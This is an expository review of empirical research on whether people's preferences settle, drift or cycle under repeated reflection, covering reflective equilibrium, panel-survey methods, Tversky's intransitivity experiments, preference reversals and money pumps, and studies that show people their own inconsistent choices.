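# Whether reflective revision of preferences converges, drifts or cycles: the empirical evidence

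## What convergence, drift and cycling would look like in data

Reflective revision means changing one's preferences or moral judgements by thinking them over, learning something relevant or arguing with other people. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and philosophers have mostly studied it one episode at a time. They know less about whether a person's views settle, drift or return to earlier positions over successive episodes, and whether different people end up with the same views.

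Suppose a person is asked whether it would be right to push a large man off a footbridge to his death so that his body stops a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. They first say yes, reasoning that they would divert the trolley onto a track with one person on it, so they ought to accept killing one to save five here too. Then they say no, because pushing someone is direct involvement in a way that pulling a lever is not. A day later they say yes again. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses this sort of vacillation to introduce the question of where moral reflection ends up.

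The return to yes shows almost nothing on its own, because three answers fit several explanations. The person may be cycling, or converging on a firm view after one last change of mind. They may also have no real view and be answering according to whatever came to mind last.

Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which a person's views would stop shifting. Nelson Goodman, writing about logic, described people making "mutual adjustments between rules and accepted inferences" until the two agree, and John Rawls extended the idea to ethics. Suppose someone believes we should maximise average well-being, then meets an argument that eugenics, which strikes them as plainly wrong, would do so. They have to revise either the principle or the judgement, and they are in equilibrium once nothing more needs revising. The method doesn't guarantee that they will reach an equilibrium,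 or that only one is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect the principles they settle on.

To idealize someone's preferences is to specify what they would want under better conditions, such as full information and longer reflection. Peter Railton and Michael Smith used idealized states of mind in accounts of well-being and of reasons for action, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that an AI act on what people's idealized wishes would have in common. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) applied the idea in an experiment. They let students reconsider hypothetical retirement investments, and assumed that the revised choices were closer to what the students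 would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. These uses of idealization work best if reflection has an end point, because if someone's view keeps alternating, what they would want on reflection depends on when they stop reflecting.

### Revision as a step that repeats

We can treat a person's preferences at one time as a state, and a revision procedure, such as sleeping on a decision or discussing it for an afternoon, as a rule that takes the current state and returns the next one. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a sequence of states, which can converge, drift or cycle.

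A *fixed point* is a set of preferences that the procedure leaves unchanged. (Rawls used "provisional fixed points" differently, for convictions that people hold for now but may give up.) *Convergence within a person* means that repeated revision brings one person to a fixed point. *Convergence between persons* means that people who start from different preferences reach the same or similar fixed points. Every person can reach a fixed point even if no two people's fixed points are similar.

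*Path dependence* means that the end point depends on the order in which people meet arguments, cases or choices. In a related example from Baumgaertner and Lassiter, Tweedledum and Tweedledee start from the same views, consider the same cases and find the same conflict between a principle and an intuition. Tweedledee ignores the intuition, Tweedledum changes the principle, and both have applied the method correctly. The difference either disappears later or leads them to different equilibria. If it leads them to different equilibria, agreement between two people may reflect similar histories of such decisions and tell us little about the moral question itself.

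*Drift* is lasting change that keeps accumulating without settling. A *cycle over time* is revision that repeatedly returns to abandoned positions, so the footbridge example, in which the person has returned only once, does not qualify. *Noise* is variation between answers to the same question that reflects no lasting change of preference. *Reversion* is a return towards the original position after the influence that changed it has ended.

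People easily confuse a cycle over time with an *intransitive preference*, which is preferring A to B, B to C and C to A at one time. Neither implies the other. Someone could hold that same circular preference every year for twenty years, in which case it is a fixed point, however odd. Someone else could rank the options A, B, C in January, then B, C, A in February and C, A, B in March, and be back at A, B, C in April. Their ranking is perfectly transitive in every month, and it cycles. A careless study can even turn this cycle into an apparent intransitivity. Ask that second person about A and B in January, B and C in February, and C and A in March, and the answers form a circle that they never believed at any one time. (Groups can produce one more kind of circle, a *majority cycle*, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A although each voter's ranking is transitive.)

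### A worked example

One short equation is enough to produce most of these patterns:

x(t+1) = m + b(x(t) − m) + noise

Here x(t) is a person's answer at round t, on a scale from 0 to 100, and m is that person's resting position. The number b sets how much of the distance from m remains after each round of revision, and a negative b means that the person overshoots m. The noise is a new random change in each round, zero on average. For now, m is 50, the person starts at 80, and there is no noise.

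| b | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 65 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 51.9 | settles |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | drifts once there is noise |
| −0.5 | 80 | 35 | 57.5 | 46.3 | 51.9 | swings that die out |
| −1 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 | oscillates for ever |

If each round adds a random nudge with a standard deviation of 4 points and b = 0.5, old nudges fade, and the answers end up scattered around 50 with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, however long the process runs. If b = 1, the resting position cancels out of the equation and every nudge is permanent, so the typical distance from the starting point is 4 points after one round and 20 after twenty-five. It keeps growing until the answers reach the ends of the scale.

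When b is negative, the first few yes-or-no answers may not show whether a person is converging. If "yes" means an answer above 50, the sequence begins yes, no, yes both for b = −0.5, where the person is converging, and for b = −1, where they never will. Noise also makes the size of the swings wander in the endless oscillation, because the nudges accumulate as they do in drift.

Different people can have different resting positions. If one person starts at 80 and rests at 70, another starts at 20 and rests at 30, and both have b = 0.5, the gap between them shrinks from 60 to 50 to 45 and eventually approaches 40. A researcher who measured only one round would correctly report that the two had moved closer together, even though they have no common end point.

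The equation cannot produce path dependence, because when b is between −1 and 1 each person has exactly one resting position. Path dependence requires a rule with at least two resting positions, such as one under which everybody above 50 moves towards 80 and everybody below 50 moves towards 20. Under that rule, an early argument that moves someone across 50 determines where they finish. To detect this, researchers would have to give people the same arguments in random orders and check whether the groups still differ long afterwards.

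### Correlations between waves

Nobody observes m or b directly. Survey researchers use panels, interviewing the same people in several waves, and usually summarise stability by the correlation between two waves. The correlation is 1 if people keep their relative positions exactly, and 0 if an earlier answer does not help predict a later one.

Suppose that 60% of the variance between people's answers comes from stable personal resting positions and the rest is temporary. The correlation between answers k rounds apart is then 0.6 + 0.4 × bᵏ. For drift, suppose that people's answers start with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each person's answer shifts every round by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 points. After k rounds, the correlation with the first wave is the square root of 400/(400 + 225k).

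| Gap in rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable positions, b = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Drift, b = 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Cycle, b = −1, no noise | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

When people vary around stable positions, the correlation between two measurements levels off as the gap between them grows. Under drift it keeps falling, and in a cycle it falls and rises. But the settled and drifting populations have the same correlation at a gap of one and nearly the same at a gap of two, so it takes a long gap to tell them apart this way.

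Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, showed the same contrast for personality traits. Their model also predicts a trait each year from its value the year before, and it includes a constant for each person. The correlation between early and later scores levels off above zero when the model includes this constant, and falls to zero when it doesn't. In pooled data on neuroticism, the tendency towards negative emotion, the correlation between age 1 and later ages dropped quickly and then flattened at around 0.20 to 0.30. A low correlation that stays level is therefore better evidence of a stable personal position than a high one that keeps falling.

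Such a curve can be misread. If everyone is converging on the same resting position, no stable differences between people remain, and the correlations fall from 0.50 to 0.25 to 0.13 and on towards zero, much as they do under drift. The spread of answers distinguishes the two, since it shrinks to a small steady size when people converge on one another and grows when they drift. An interviewer who visits only on every second round of the cycle in the table will find a correlation of 1.00 and wrongly conclude that nobody changes their mind. If some people's cycles are longer than others', the dips and peaks blur into what looks like noise.

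### Why two waves are too few

Suppose a person answers 80 before a discussion and 60 after it. These two answers fit four different patterns. The person may be converging on 40, in which case their next answers are 50 and 45. The discussion may have shifted them permanently, so they stay at 60. Its effect may have been temporary, so they return to 80 and stay there. Or they may be alternating between 80 and 60, so their next answers are 80 and 60 again. A third wave would be enough to identify convergence or a lasting shift, but telling reversion from a cycle takes a fourth.

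The 20 points might also be noise. In a 2003 textbook that *A Framework for Investigating Change over Time* quotes, Singer and Willett write that two waves cannot reveal the shape of a person's path and that they confuse true change with measurement error. Smith and Stephenson had met the same problem in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They thought it difficult at best to separate true change from error by asking people the same question twice.

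A third wave helps in a rather neat way. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, imagine one respondent who gets the same question every year, and write down two accounts of the answer:

y(t) = y(t−1) + v

y(t) = U + v

In the upper equation, the person starts from last year's answer and adds whatever is new, v, which then stays. In the lower one, they have a settled baseline U, and v is gone by the following year. If change lasts, the second answer already contains everything useful in the first, so the best guess for wave three is the wave-two answer, which is 60 for the person who went from 80 to 60. If people have settled baselines, the best guess is the average of both earlier answers, which is 70 for the same person. Kiley and Vaisey estimate across many respondents how much more weight the second answer deserves. They acknowledge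 that if people make lasting changes in every interval, including changes back again, their method cannot distinguish this from a settled baseline with a lot of noise.

In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) advise assuming by default that when someone changes a survey answer, the change is not permanent. This assumption is sensible for the footbridge case too, though it comes from people who answered a questionnaire every two years and may not have reflected on anything in between.

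Three waves are a bare minimum. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) notes that three are too few to test the assumptions of a standard model for separating unreliability from change, since reliability might improve over time. Fraley and Roberts would prefer many more. The panel's length also matters. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that researchers had concluded from short panels that lasting change is rare after the formative years, but that in long panels attitudes do change after major life transitions.

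### Controls, placebos and the wish to please

Adding more survey waves is not enough to identify what caused a change, so a study also needs a control group that answers the same questions on the same dates without going through the procedure. If support for a policy falls after a weekend of deliberation, for example, it may have fallen everywhere because of the news.

Being in a study can also change people. Kiley and Vaisey point out that repeated interviews may push respondents to form a new view, or to repeat an old answer to stay consistent. A control group with the same interview schedule will share that distortion, but a further group that answers only at the end would expose it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston argued in 2021 that survey experimenters need not worry much about questioning the same people before and after a treatment, but *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments*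 objects that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional respondents.

Studies that invite people to revise their choices also need a placebo, because some people will change an answer just because they are offered the chance. Benjamin and colleagues showed students pairs of their own earlier choices, and in roughly half of these offers the choices were already consistent. Students who attended both sessions revised 46.0% of the time when their choices were inconsistent and 1.9% of the time when they were consistent. This is good evidence that the offer alone does not explain the revisions. A randomized placebo would give stronger evidence, because people may hold their consistent choices more firmly to begin with, and they are under no pressure to revise a pair with no visible conflict.

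The hardest thing to rule out is what economists call an experimenter demand effect, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to see and supply it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people whether they wanted certain rules of consistent choice, such as transitivity, to make decisions for them, and included the opposite of each rule as a check. About 85% wanted the real rules and about 10% the reversed ones, so participants were not agreeing to just anything. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports the criticism that nonsensical alternatives may have made the real rules look artificially attractive. The criticism has some merit, because a nonsensical option can expose participants who agree to everything but not those who have worked out which answer looks clever. Nielsen and Rehbeck's other safeguard seems stronger. When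 a choice broke a rule that the person had endorsed, they could change the choice, drop the rule, do some of both, or leave the conflict unresolved.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately induced demand effects in 11 classic tasks and obtained bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies and finds an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with considerable variation. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is usually enough to deal with them.

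That seems right for a single measurement, but the effect can build up over repeated revisions if the pressure acts afresh in every round. With a standard deviation of 20 points between people, 0.13 standard deviations is a push of 2.6 points. In the equation above, someone with b = 0.5 who gets that push every round settles 5.2 points away from where they would otherwise have ended up. With b = 1 the pushes add up, and after ten rounds the person has moved 26 points in the direction they thought the experimenter wanted.

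## Intransitive choices and preference reversals

To know what reflection does to preferences, we need to know how consistent they are without it. Psychologists and economists have mostly studied this with small gambles, because a gamble has few features and the experimenter can pay out the result. They have found some people whose preferences seem intransitive, and many more who choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down.

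### Tversky's gambles

An employer might hire the more intelligent of two applicants unless their test scores are within three points of each other, in which case the more experienced one gets the job. If each of three or more applicants scores two points lower than the one before and has more experience, the employer prefers each applicant to the previous one, but prefers the first to the last.

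Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to catch people using this kind of rule.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. A 1/24 difference in the chance of winning is hard to see on a disc, while a 25-cent difference in the prize is obvious. Tversky therefore expected some people to choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, but the better chance of winning between gambles as far apart as a and e.

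Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight who already leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. He counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time.

By this standard, six of the eight were intransitive, and Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity for five. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Afterwards the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

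Tversky wanted to know whether reliable intransitivity could occur at all, so the eight students he selected reveal little about how common it is. The 36 other students who attended a single session give a better indication. Thirteen of them, about a third, met his selection criterion with the gambles above, which were designed to produce intransitive choices. Modest changes to the gambles lowered that number to six when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning, and to eight when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes.

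He found something similar when students chose between imaginary college applicants. He kept 15 of the 36 students, and their choices were circular in 31% of the sets of three applicants, though none of the 15 had noticed. He would have expected 20% if their preferences were transitive but they chose unreliably.

Outside a laboratory, people have little opportunity to notice that their choices are intransitive, because they seldom compare the last option with the first. Tversky describes a car buyer who plans to buy the basic model for $2,089 but then accepts power steering, a radio and power brakes, each of which seems cheap next to the price of the car. The buyer ends up paying $2,593, and might well prefer the basic model if offered it again. Such intransitivity also produces path dependence. If a committee picks an applicant through a series of pairwise comparisons, the winner depends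 on which pairs it compares first.

### When a changing ranking looks like a circle

Tversky's standard counts an option as preferred if it is chosen more than half the time, so a ranking that changes can look like a cycle, as in the careless study in the previous section. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), give the example of an adviser whose student repeatedly offers her a choice of two meeting places. She always picks the one nearer to the room where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over many meetings, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

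A stricter test allows for this. Suppose that a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, and that the ranking can change as often as it likes. Whenever they rank A over B and B over C, they must also rank A over C. If they rank A over B 90% of the time and B over C 85% of the time, the two have to coincide at least 75% of the time, so they must choose A over C at least that often. In general:

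P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This is the *triangle inequality*, and it has to hold however we label the three options. Here are two invented people:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Left-hand side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.90 | passes |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.15 | fails |

Ann's choices could come from transitive rankings, even though she looks intransitive because she usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. She would choose with exactly these frequencies if she ranked the options A > B > C 40% of the time, B > C > A 25% of the time, C > A > B 25% of the time and C > B > A 10% of the time. No mixture of transitive rankings gives Ben's frequencies, so his preferences must be cyclic at least 15% of the time, although he looks transitive because he usually chooses A over B, B over C and A over C.

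Observed frequencies come from a limited number of choices, so a small violation may be due to chance. The student described above, who chose e over a 85% of the time, broke six of the 20 triangle inequalities that apply to five gambles, but none by more than 0.15. Regenwetter and colleagues found that, with 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for these violations (p = 0.34). Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one student's violations were statistically significant. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne repeated Tversky's own test with the correct statistical distribution, and again only one student's violation remained significant.

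Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set of cash gambles with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. One student broke the inequalities significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did with the other prizes. The test had reasonable power, since it caught 77% of randomly drawn violations in simulations with as many choices per pair. They also checked 107 sets of pooled answers from earlier studies and found significant violations in four, about as many as chance would produce.

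The test can miss intransitive preferences, though. Someone whose preferences cycle in one direction half the time and in the other direction the other half would choose each option 50% of the time in every pair, and pass easily. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data. They also have to assume that each choice is an independent draw from the person's rankings, which would be wrong if people remember their answers or stay in one frame of mind for a whole session. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson supported Tversky's conclusion, although it did not consider a shifting mixture of rankings.

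In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) analysed whole patterns of answers rather than frequencies for one pair at a time. They allowed each person to have a true pattern of preferences, transitive or not, and each choice to have its own error rate. They estimated the error rates from how often people contradicted themselves when given the same choice twice. A person whose preferences are truly circular should produce the same circle again. Few people did, and the data were consistent with every participant being transitive. This method could have detected intransitive people whom the triangle inequality misses, so the result is a useful check on Regenwetter and colleagues' conclusion.

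Psychologists are still working on explanations of the intransitive choices that do occur. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024), for instance, compares accounts in which people ignore some of the information, like Tversky's employer, with accounts in which they weigh all of it. In newer theoretical work, *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) derives a bound on choice frequencies that includes the triangle inequality as a special case. It also shows that experiments with randomly drawn gambles can't detect violations of expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, whatever the participants answer. They can't detect intransitivity because, if the experimenter draws new gambles for every question, hardly any gamble appears in two pairs, so no three choices can form a circle. The largest collection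 of choices between gambles is of this kind, so having thousands of participants doesn't help it detect intransitive choices.

Stable intransitive preferences are therefore probably rare. But the same experiments show that people often answer the same question differently within an hour, which is one more reason for studies of reflection to include a control group.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

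Preference reversals are much more common. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets with about the same average winnings. One was a safe bet, with a good chance of a modest prize, and the other was a long shot, with a smaller chance of a large one. People first chose between the two and later priced each bet separately. If both answers come from the same preferences, the bet someone chooses should also get the higher price.

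| Participants | Task | Chose the safe bet: priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot: priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | selling prices, bets played for money | 56% | 11% |

The reversals run heavily in one direction, which should not happen if they are careless slips. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this by assuming that a proportion p of true preferences favour the safe bet, and that people make random errors both when choosing and when pricing. Under these assumptions, p(1 − p) can be calculated from people's answers. It cannot exceed 0.25, but in all three experiments the calculated value was between 0.27 and 0.32, so no combination of error rates can explain the results.

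The third experiment, though small, is the most relevant to reflection. Participants made each choice and set each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Only the final answers counted. Eleven of the 14 participants still reversed at least once. They had reconsidered each answer separately, which doesn't help much if the problem is an inconsistency between a choice and a price.

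Lichtenstein and Slovic also released a transcript of an interview with one student about these two bets:

* Long shot: 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, otherwise lose 150.
* Safe bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, otherwise lose 100.

On average the long shot pays 385 points and the safe bet 386. The student chose the safe bet all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet.

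Lichtenstein then turned him into a *money pump*, someone whose preferences let another person take money from them repeatedly. She sold him the long shot for 550 points, the value he had given it. He preferred the safe bet, so she traded him the safe bet for the long shot. Then she bought the safe bet from him for 401 points, one more than his price. She had both bets back and was 149 points ahead, and his stated preferences would have let her repeat the trades.

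The student seems to have gone wrong in pricing the long shot. He couldn't reasonably ask more than 400 points for the safe bet, because that is the most it can pay, but he had plenty of room to overprice the long shot. He defended his price of 550 as roughly a third of the 1,600 prize, which ignores the likely loss of 150. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people setting a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, but not by enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and the chance of winning matters more to them.

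Economists had reason to suspect that the reversals were an experimental artefact, since most of the early participants had no money at stake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) changed the method in several ways, including using real payments, but the reversals persisted (Collins and James, 2015). Grether and Plott even found more reversals when people had money at stake, though later researchers have questioned the measure behind that comparison. Gambling experience doesn't seem to prevent reversals either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

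### Regret theory and genuine circles

A preference reversal could come from bad pricing or from intransitive preferences. Offering the student a choice between the long shot and a certain 450 points would help tell them apart. We know that he prefers the safe bet to the long shot, and he would take 450 points over the safe bet, which can't pay more than 400. If he also takes the 450 points over the long shot, his choices are transitive and his price of 550 was too high. If he takes the long shot, he prefers the long shot to 450 points, 450 points to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot, so his choices form a cycle even without the prices.

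Regret theory gives a reason to expect circles of this kind. According to the theory, people choosing between two options compare what each would give them in every possible situation, and large differences count for more than their share because people dislike missing out on a lot. Take three options whose result depends on which of three equally likely tickets comes up:

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
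|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £11 | £1 | £1 |
| Safe bet | £7 | £7 | £0 |
| Certain sum | £5 | £5 | £5 |

Suppose a person squares each difference, then adds up the squares for and against each option. The safe bet beats the long shot by 36 on ticket 2 to 17 on the other tickets. The certain sum beats the safe bet by 25 to 8, but the long shot beats the certain sum by 36 to 32. The person's preferences form a cycle even though they use the same rule and all the information every time, without confusion or carelessness.

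Regret theory allows circles in this direction only. It rules out preferring the long shot to the safe bet, the safe bet to the certain sum, and the certain sum to the long shot. It can therefore also explain why reversals are so lopsided. In the circle it allows, the person values the long shot at more than £5 and the safe bet at less, so they will price the long shot higher and still choose the safe bet.

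Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (*Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, 1991) tested this prediction with choices alone. They left out prices because several economists had shown that the usual methods of paying participants could distort stated prices or choices even if people's preferences were transitive. They still found systematic violations of transitivity, in the direction regret theory predicts. But *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) had concluded that intransitivity could not adequately explain the reversals, and that the main cause was people overpricing long shots. The two findings are compatible if some people have circular preferences but most reversals come from pricing.

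*Risky decision making* (2016) argues that transitive models can also explain the circles that Loomes and colleagues found, if people differ in their preferences and make errors. Suppose, for example, that 100 people all prefer the certain sum to the safe bet and the safe bet to the long shot. They never make mistakes about neighbouring options, but they find the certain sum and the long shot hard to compare, and mistakenly choose the long shot 20% of the time. We would see about 20 circles in the direction that regret theory predicts and none in the other, although nobody has an intransitive preference. If we asked all the questions again, only about four people would produce the circle both times, whereas 20 people with truly circular preferences would all repeat it. So finding more circles in the predicted direction isn't enough to confirm regret theory, and the test needs the kind of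 repetition that Birnbaum and Schmidt used.

### Whether repetition removes the reversals

People may reverse their preferences only because the task is unfamiliar. Charles Plott developed this idea as the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. The hypothesis is that people have consistent underlying preferences, and that practice with real incentives and feedback helps them discover these. In terms of the equation in the previous section, this means each person's resting position m existed before the experiment, and the errors shrink with practice.

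In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), Chu and Chu made participants whose choices and prices conflicted carry out a cycle of trades that lost them real money, known as a money pump. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), reviewing this and later studies in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that people quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit and applied the lesson to new bets. In a 2003 study by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the lesson even carried over to imaginary lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly because people lowered their prices for the long shots. Cherry and Shogren later found that describing a money pump was enough to teach the lesson, without taking anyone's money.

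This is good evidence that people can learn to be consistent, but weaker evidence that they discover what they wanted all along. Lowering the price of the long shot is the right correction if the price was a mistake, but it is also an easy way to stop losing money. The student in Lichtenstein's interview saw that a price of 399 would solve his problem, but said he would be doing it "just to make myself look rational". Loomes and colleagues add that people rarely meet a money pump in ordinary life outside a confidence trick, so these experiments don't show that people would learn the same consistency from normal buying and selling.

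Normal markets give people weaker feedback, and only on some mistakes. Suppose someone bids £12 for a mug that is worth £10 to them. If the price turns out to be £11, they buy it and regret it, and may bid less next time. If the price is £15, they don't get the mug, and if it is £8, they are happy with their purchase. They have no reason in either case to notice that their bid was too high.

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets in repeated auctions, where the person asking the least sold their bet at the second-lowest asking price. Reversals became somewhat less frequent and much less lopsided. But participants also moved their asking prices towards the market prices they had just seen, which Loomes and colleagues call *shaping*. This makes the result weaker support for Plott than it appears, because you can't learn how much you would enjoy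 a gamble from other people's prices.

Shaping can remove a preference reversal without anyone discovering what they prefer. Suppose the student prices his two bets in a series of auctions where the market price stays at 350 points for the long shot and 390 for the safe bet, and after each round he moves his prices halfway to the market prices. His price for the long shot falls from 550 to 450, 400 and then 375, while his price for the safe bet falls from 400 to about 391. After three rounds, his prices agree with his choice. If the market price of the long shot had been 600, his prices would still have converged to the market prices, but the reversal would have remained.

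An experiment with coffee mugs gives a clearer sign of shaping. People usually ask more for a mug than they would pay for one. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) held repeated auctions, some for buyers and some for sellers, with ten people in each. When the second-best offer set the price, buyers raised their bids over time and sellers lowered theirs, so the gap between them closed. When the ninth-best offer set the price, buyers lowered their bids and sellers raised theirs. If repetition simply revealed how much people valued a mug, the pricing rule should not have mattered. However, List and Shogren (1999) found only small shaping effects in auctions for sandwiches that might carry pathogens, and none when bidders had fuller information about what they were buying.

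Loomes and colleagues designed repeated markets to control for shaping. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank as people gained experience, but preference reversals, in which people's valuations conflict with their choices, did not fade. They looked separately at the marginal traders, whose offers set the market price and whose mistakes a market should be best at correcting. The results cast doubt on whether even these traders end up with consistent preferences.

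## What people do when shown that their choices conflict

A researcher can point out that people's choices are inconsistent and ask what they want to do about it, rather than making them lose money through markets or money pumps. The statistician Leonard Savage described doing this to himself in a 1954 book. Two of his choices broke one of the axioms, or consistency rules, that he was proposing for rational choice. He changed one of the choices and wrote, in a passage that Nielsen and Rehbeck quote, that he had "corrected an error".

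Savage's axiom says roughly that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. Two choices from *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* show how people come to break it:

* First choice: €15 for certain, or a gamble with a 50% chance of €15, a 30% chance of €24 and a 20% chance of nothing.
* Second choice: a 50% chance of €15, or a 30% chance of €24.

Both options in the first choice include a 50% chance of €15. Removing it from both gives the second choice, so anyone who takes the certain €15 in the first should also take the 50% chance of €15 in the second. But it is tempting to take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of a bigger prize in the second. Savage himself made conflicting choices when the economist Maurice Allais gave him a similar pair. Economists usually work with a rule closely related to Savage's, the *independence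 axiom*.

### Arguing for and against an axiom

MacCrimmon (1968) tried Savage's exercise on business executives. They made choices, read arguments for and against five axioms, discussed them with him for about half an hour, and could then revise their choices. According to Benjamin and colleagues, most choices satisfied the axioms either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had unintentionally steered the executives.

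In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky replaced the conversation with written arguments. Few participants changed their choices after reading why those choices broke the axiom. In a second experiment, people read arguments on both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, yet in Allais's problem most of them chose as the axiom requires. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) found a similar mismatch when they asked people to rate 20 rules. People tended to rate common reasons for breaking the axioms above the axioms, but their choices often contradicted their ratings.

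Slovic and Tversky's study had only 29 participants, who chose between imaginary gambles. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom Now?*, Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated it with real payments and a larger sample. They gave people statements that challenged their earlier choices and then let them revise. Many kept the choices that broke Savage's axiom, and a further study in 2025 had the same result.

So written arguments do little to persuade people to accept Savage's axiom. People may reject the axiom, or they may not follow the argument. A fuller explanation would help them follow it, but Slovic and Tversky pointed out that it would also put them under more pressure to agree.

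### Showing people their own answers side by side

Benjamin and colleagues showed students pairs of their own conflicting answers and asked whether it made sense to answer differently. They gave no arguments and never stated an axiom. Of the 596 students, 237 repeated the whole procedure two to four weeks later, which makes this the most useful of these experiments for learning where repeated revision leads.

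The students chose between plans for retirement income. In one version, an investor aged 35 can take a safe option that will pay $100,000 a year, or a risky one that is equally likely to do well or badly. An investor who takes the risky option chooses again at 50. After a good run, the choice is between $150,000 a year and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. After a bad run, it is between $72,000 and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. This makes five complete plans, counting the safe option.

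Students saw these plans presented in seven ways. For example, an investor could take the risky plan and gamble again only after a bad run. One presentation shows this as a 50% chance of $150,000, and otherwise a second gamble between $108,000 and $52,000. Another shows a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. The amounts and chances are the same in both, but at first the students contradicted themselves in 26.1% of such comparisons.

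Each of six axioms requires the same answer in two neighbouring presentations. Together with transitivity and two technical assumptions, these axioms amount to expected utility theory. Breaking the independence axiom into small steps this way let students judge each step without being given an explanation.

Each session had four rounds of revision. In the first and third, students saw their inconsistent pairs of answers, mixed with consistent pairs as placebos, and could change one answer, both or neither. In the second and fourth, they saw any set of plans that they had ranked in a cycle, and could either put the plans in order or tick a box refusing to.

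| | Session 1, start | Session 1, end | Session 2, start | Session 2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent answers, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| Intransitive sets of choices per student, out of 3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

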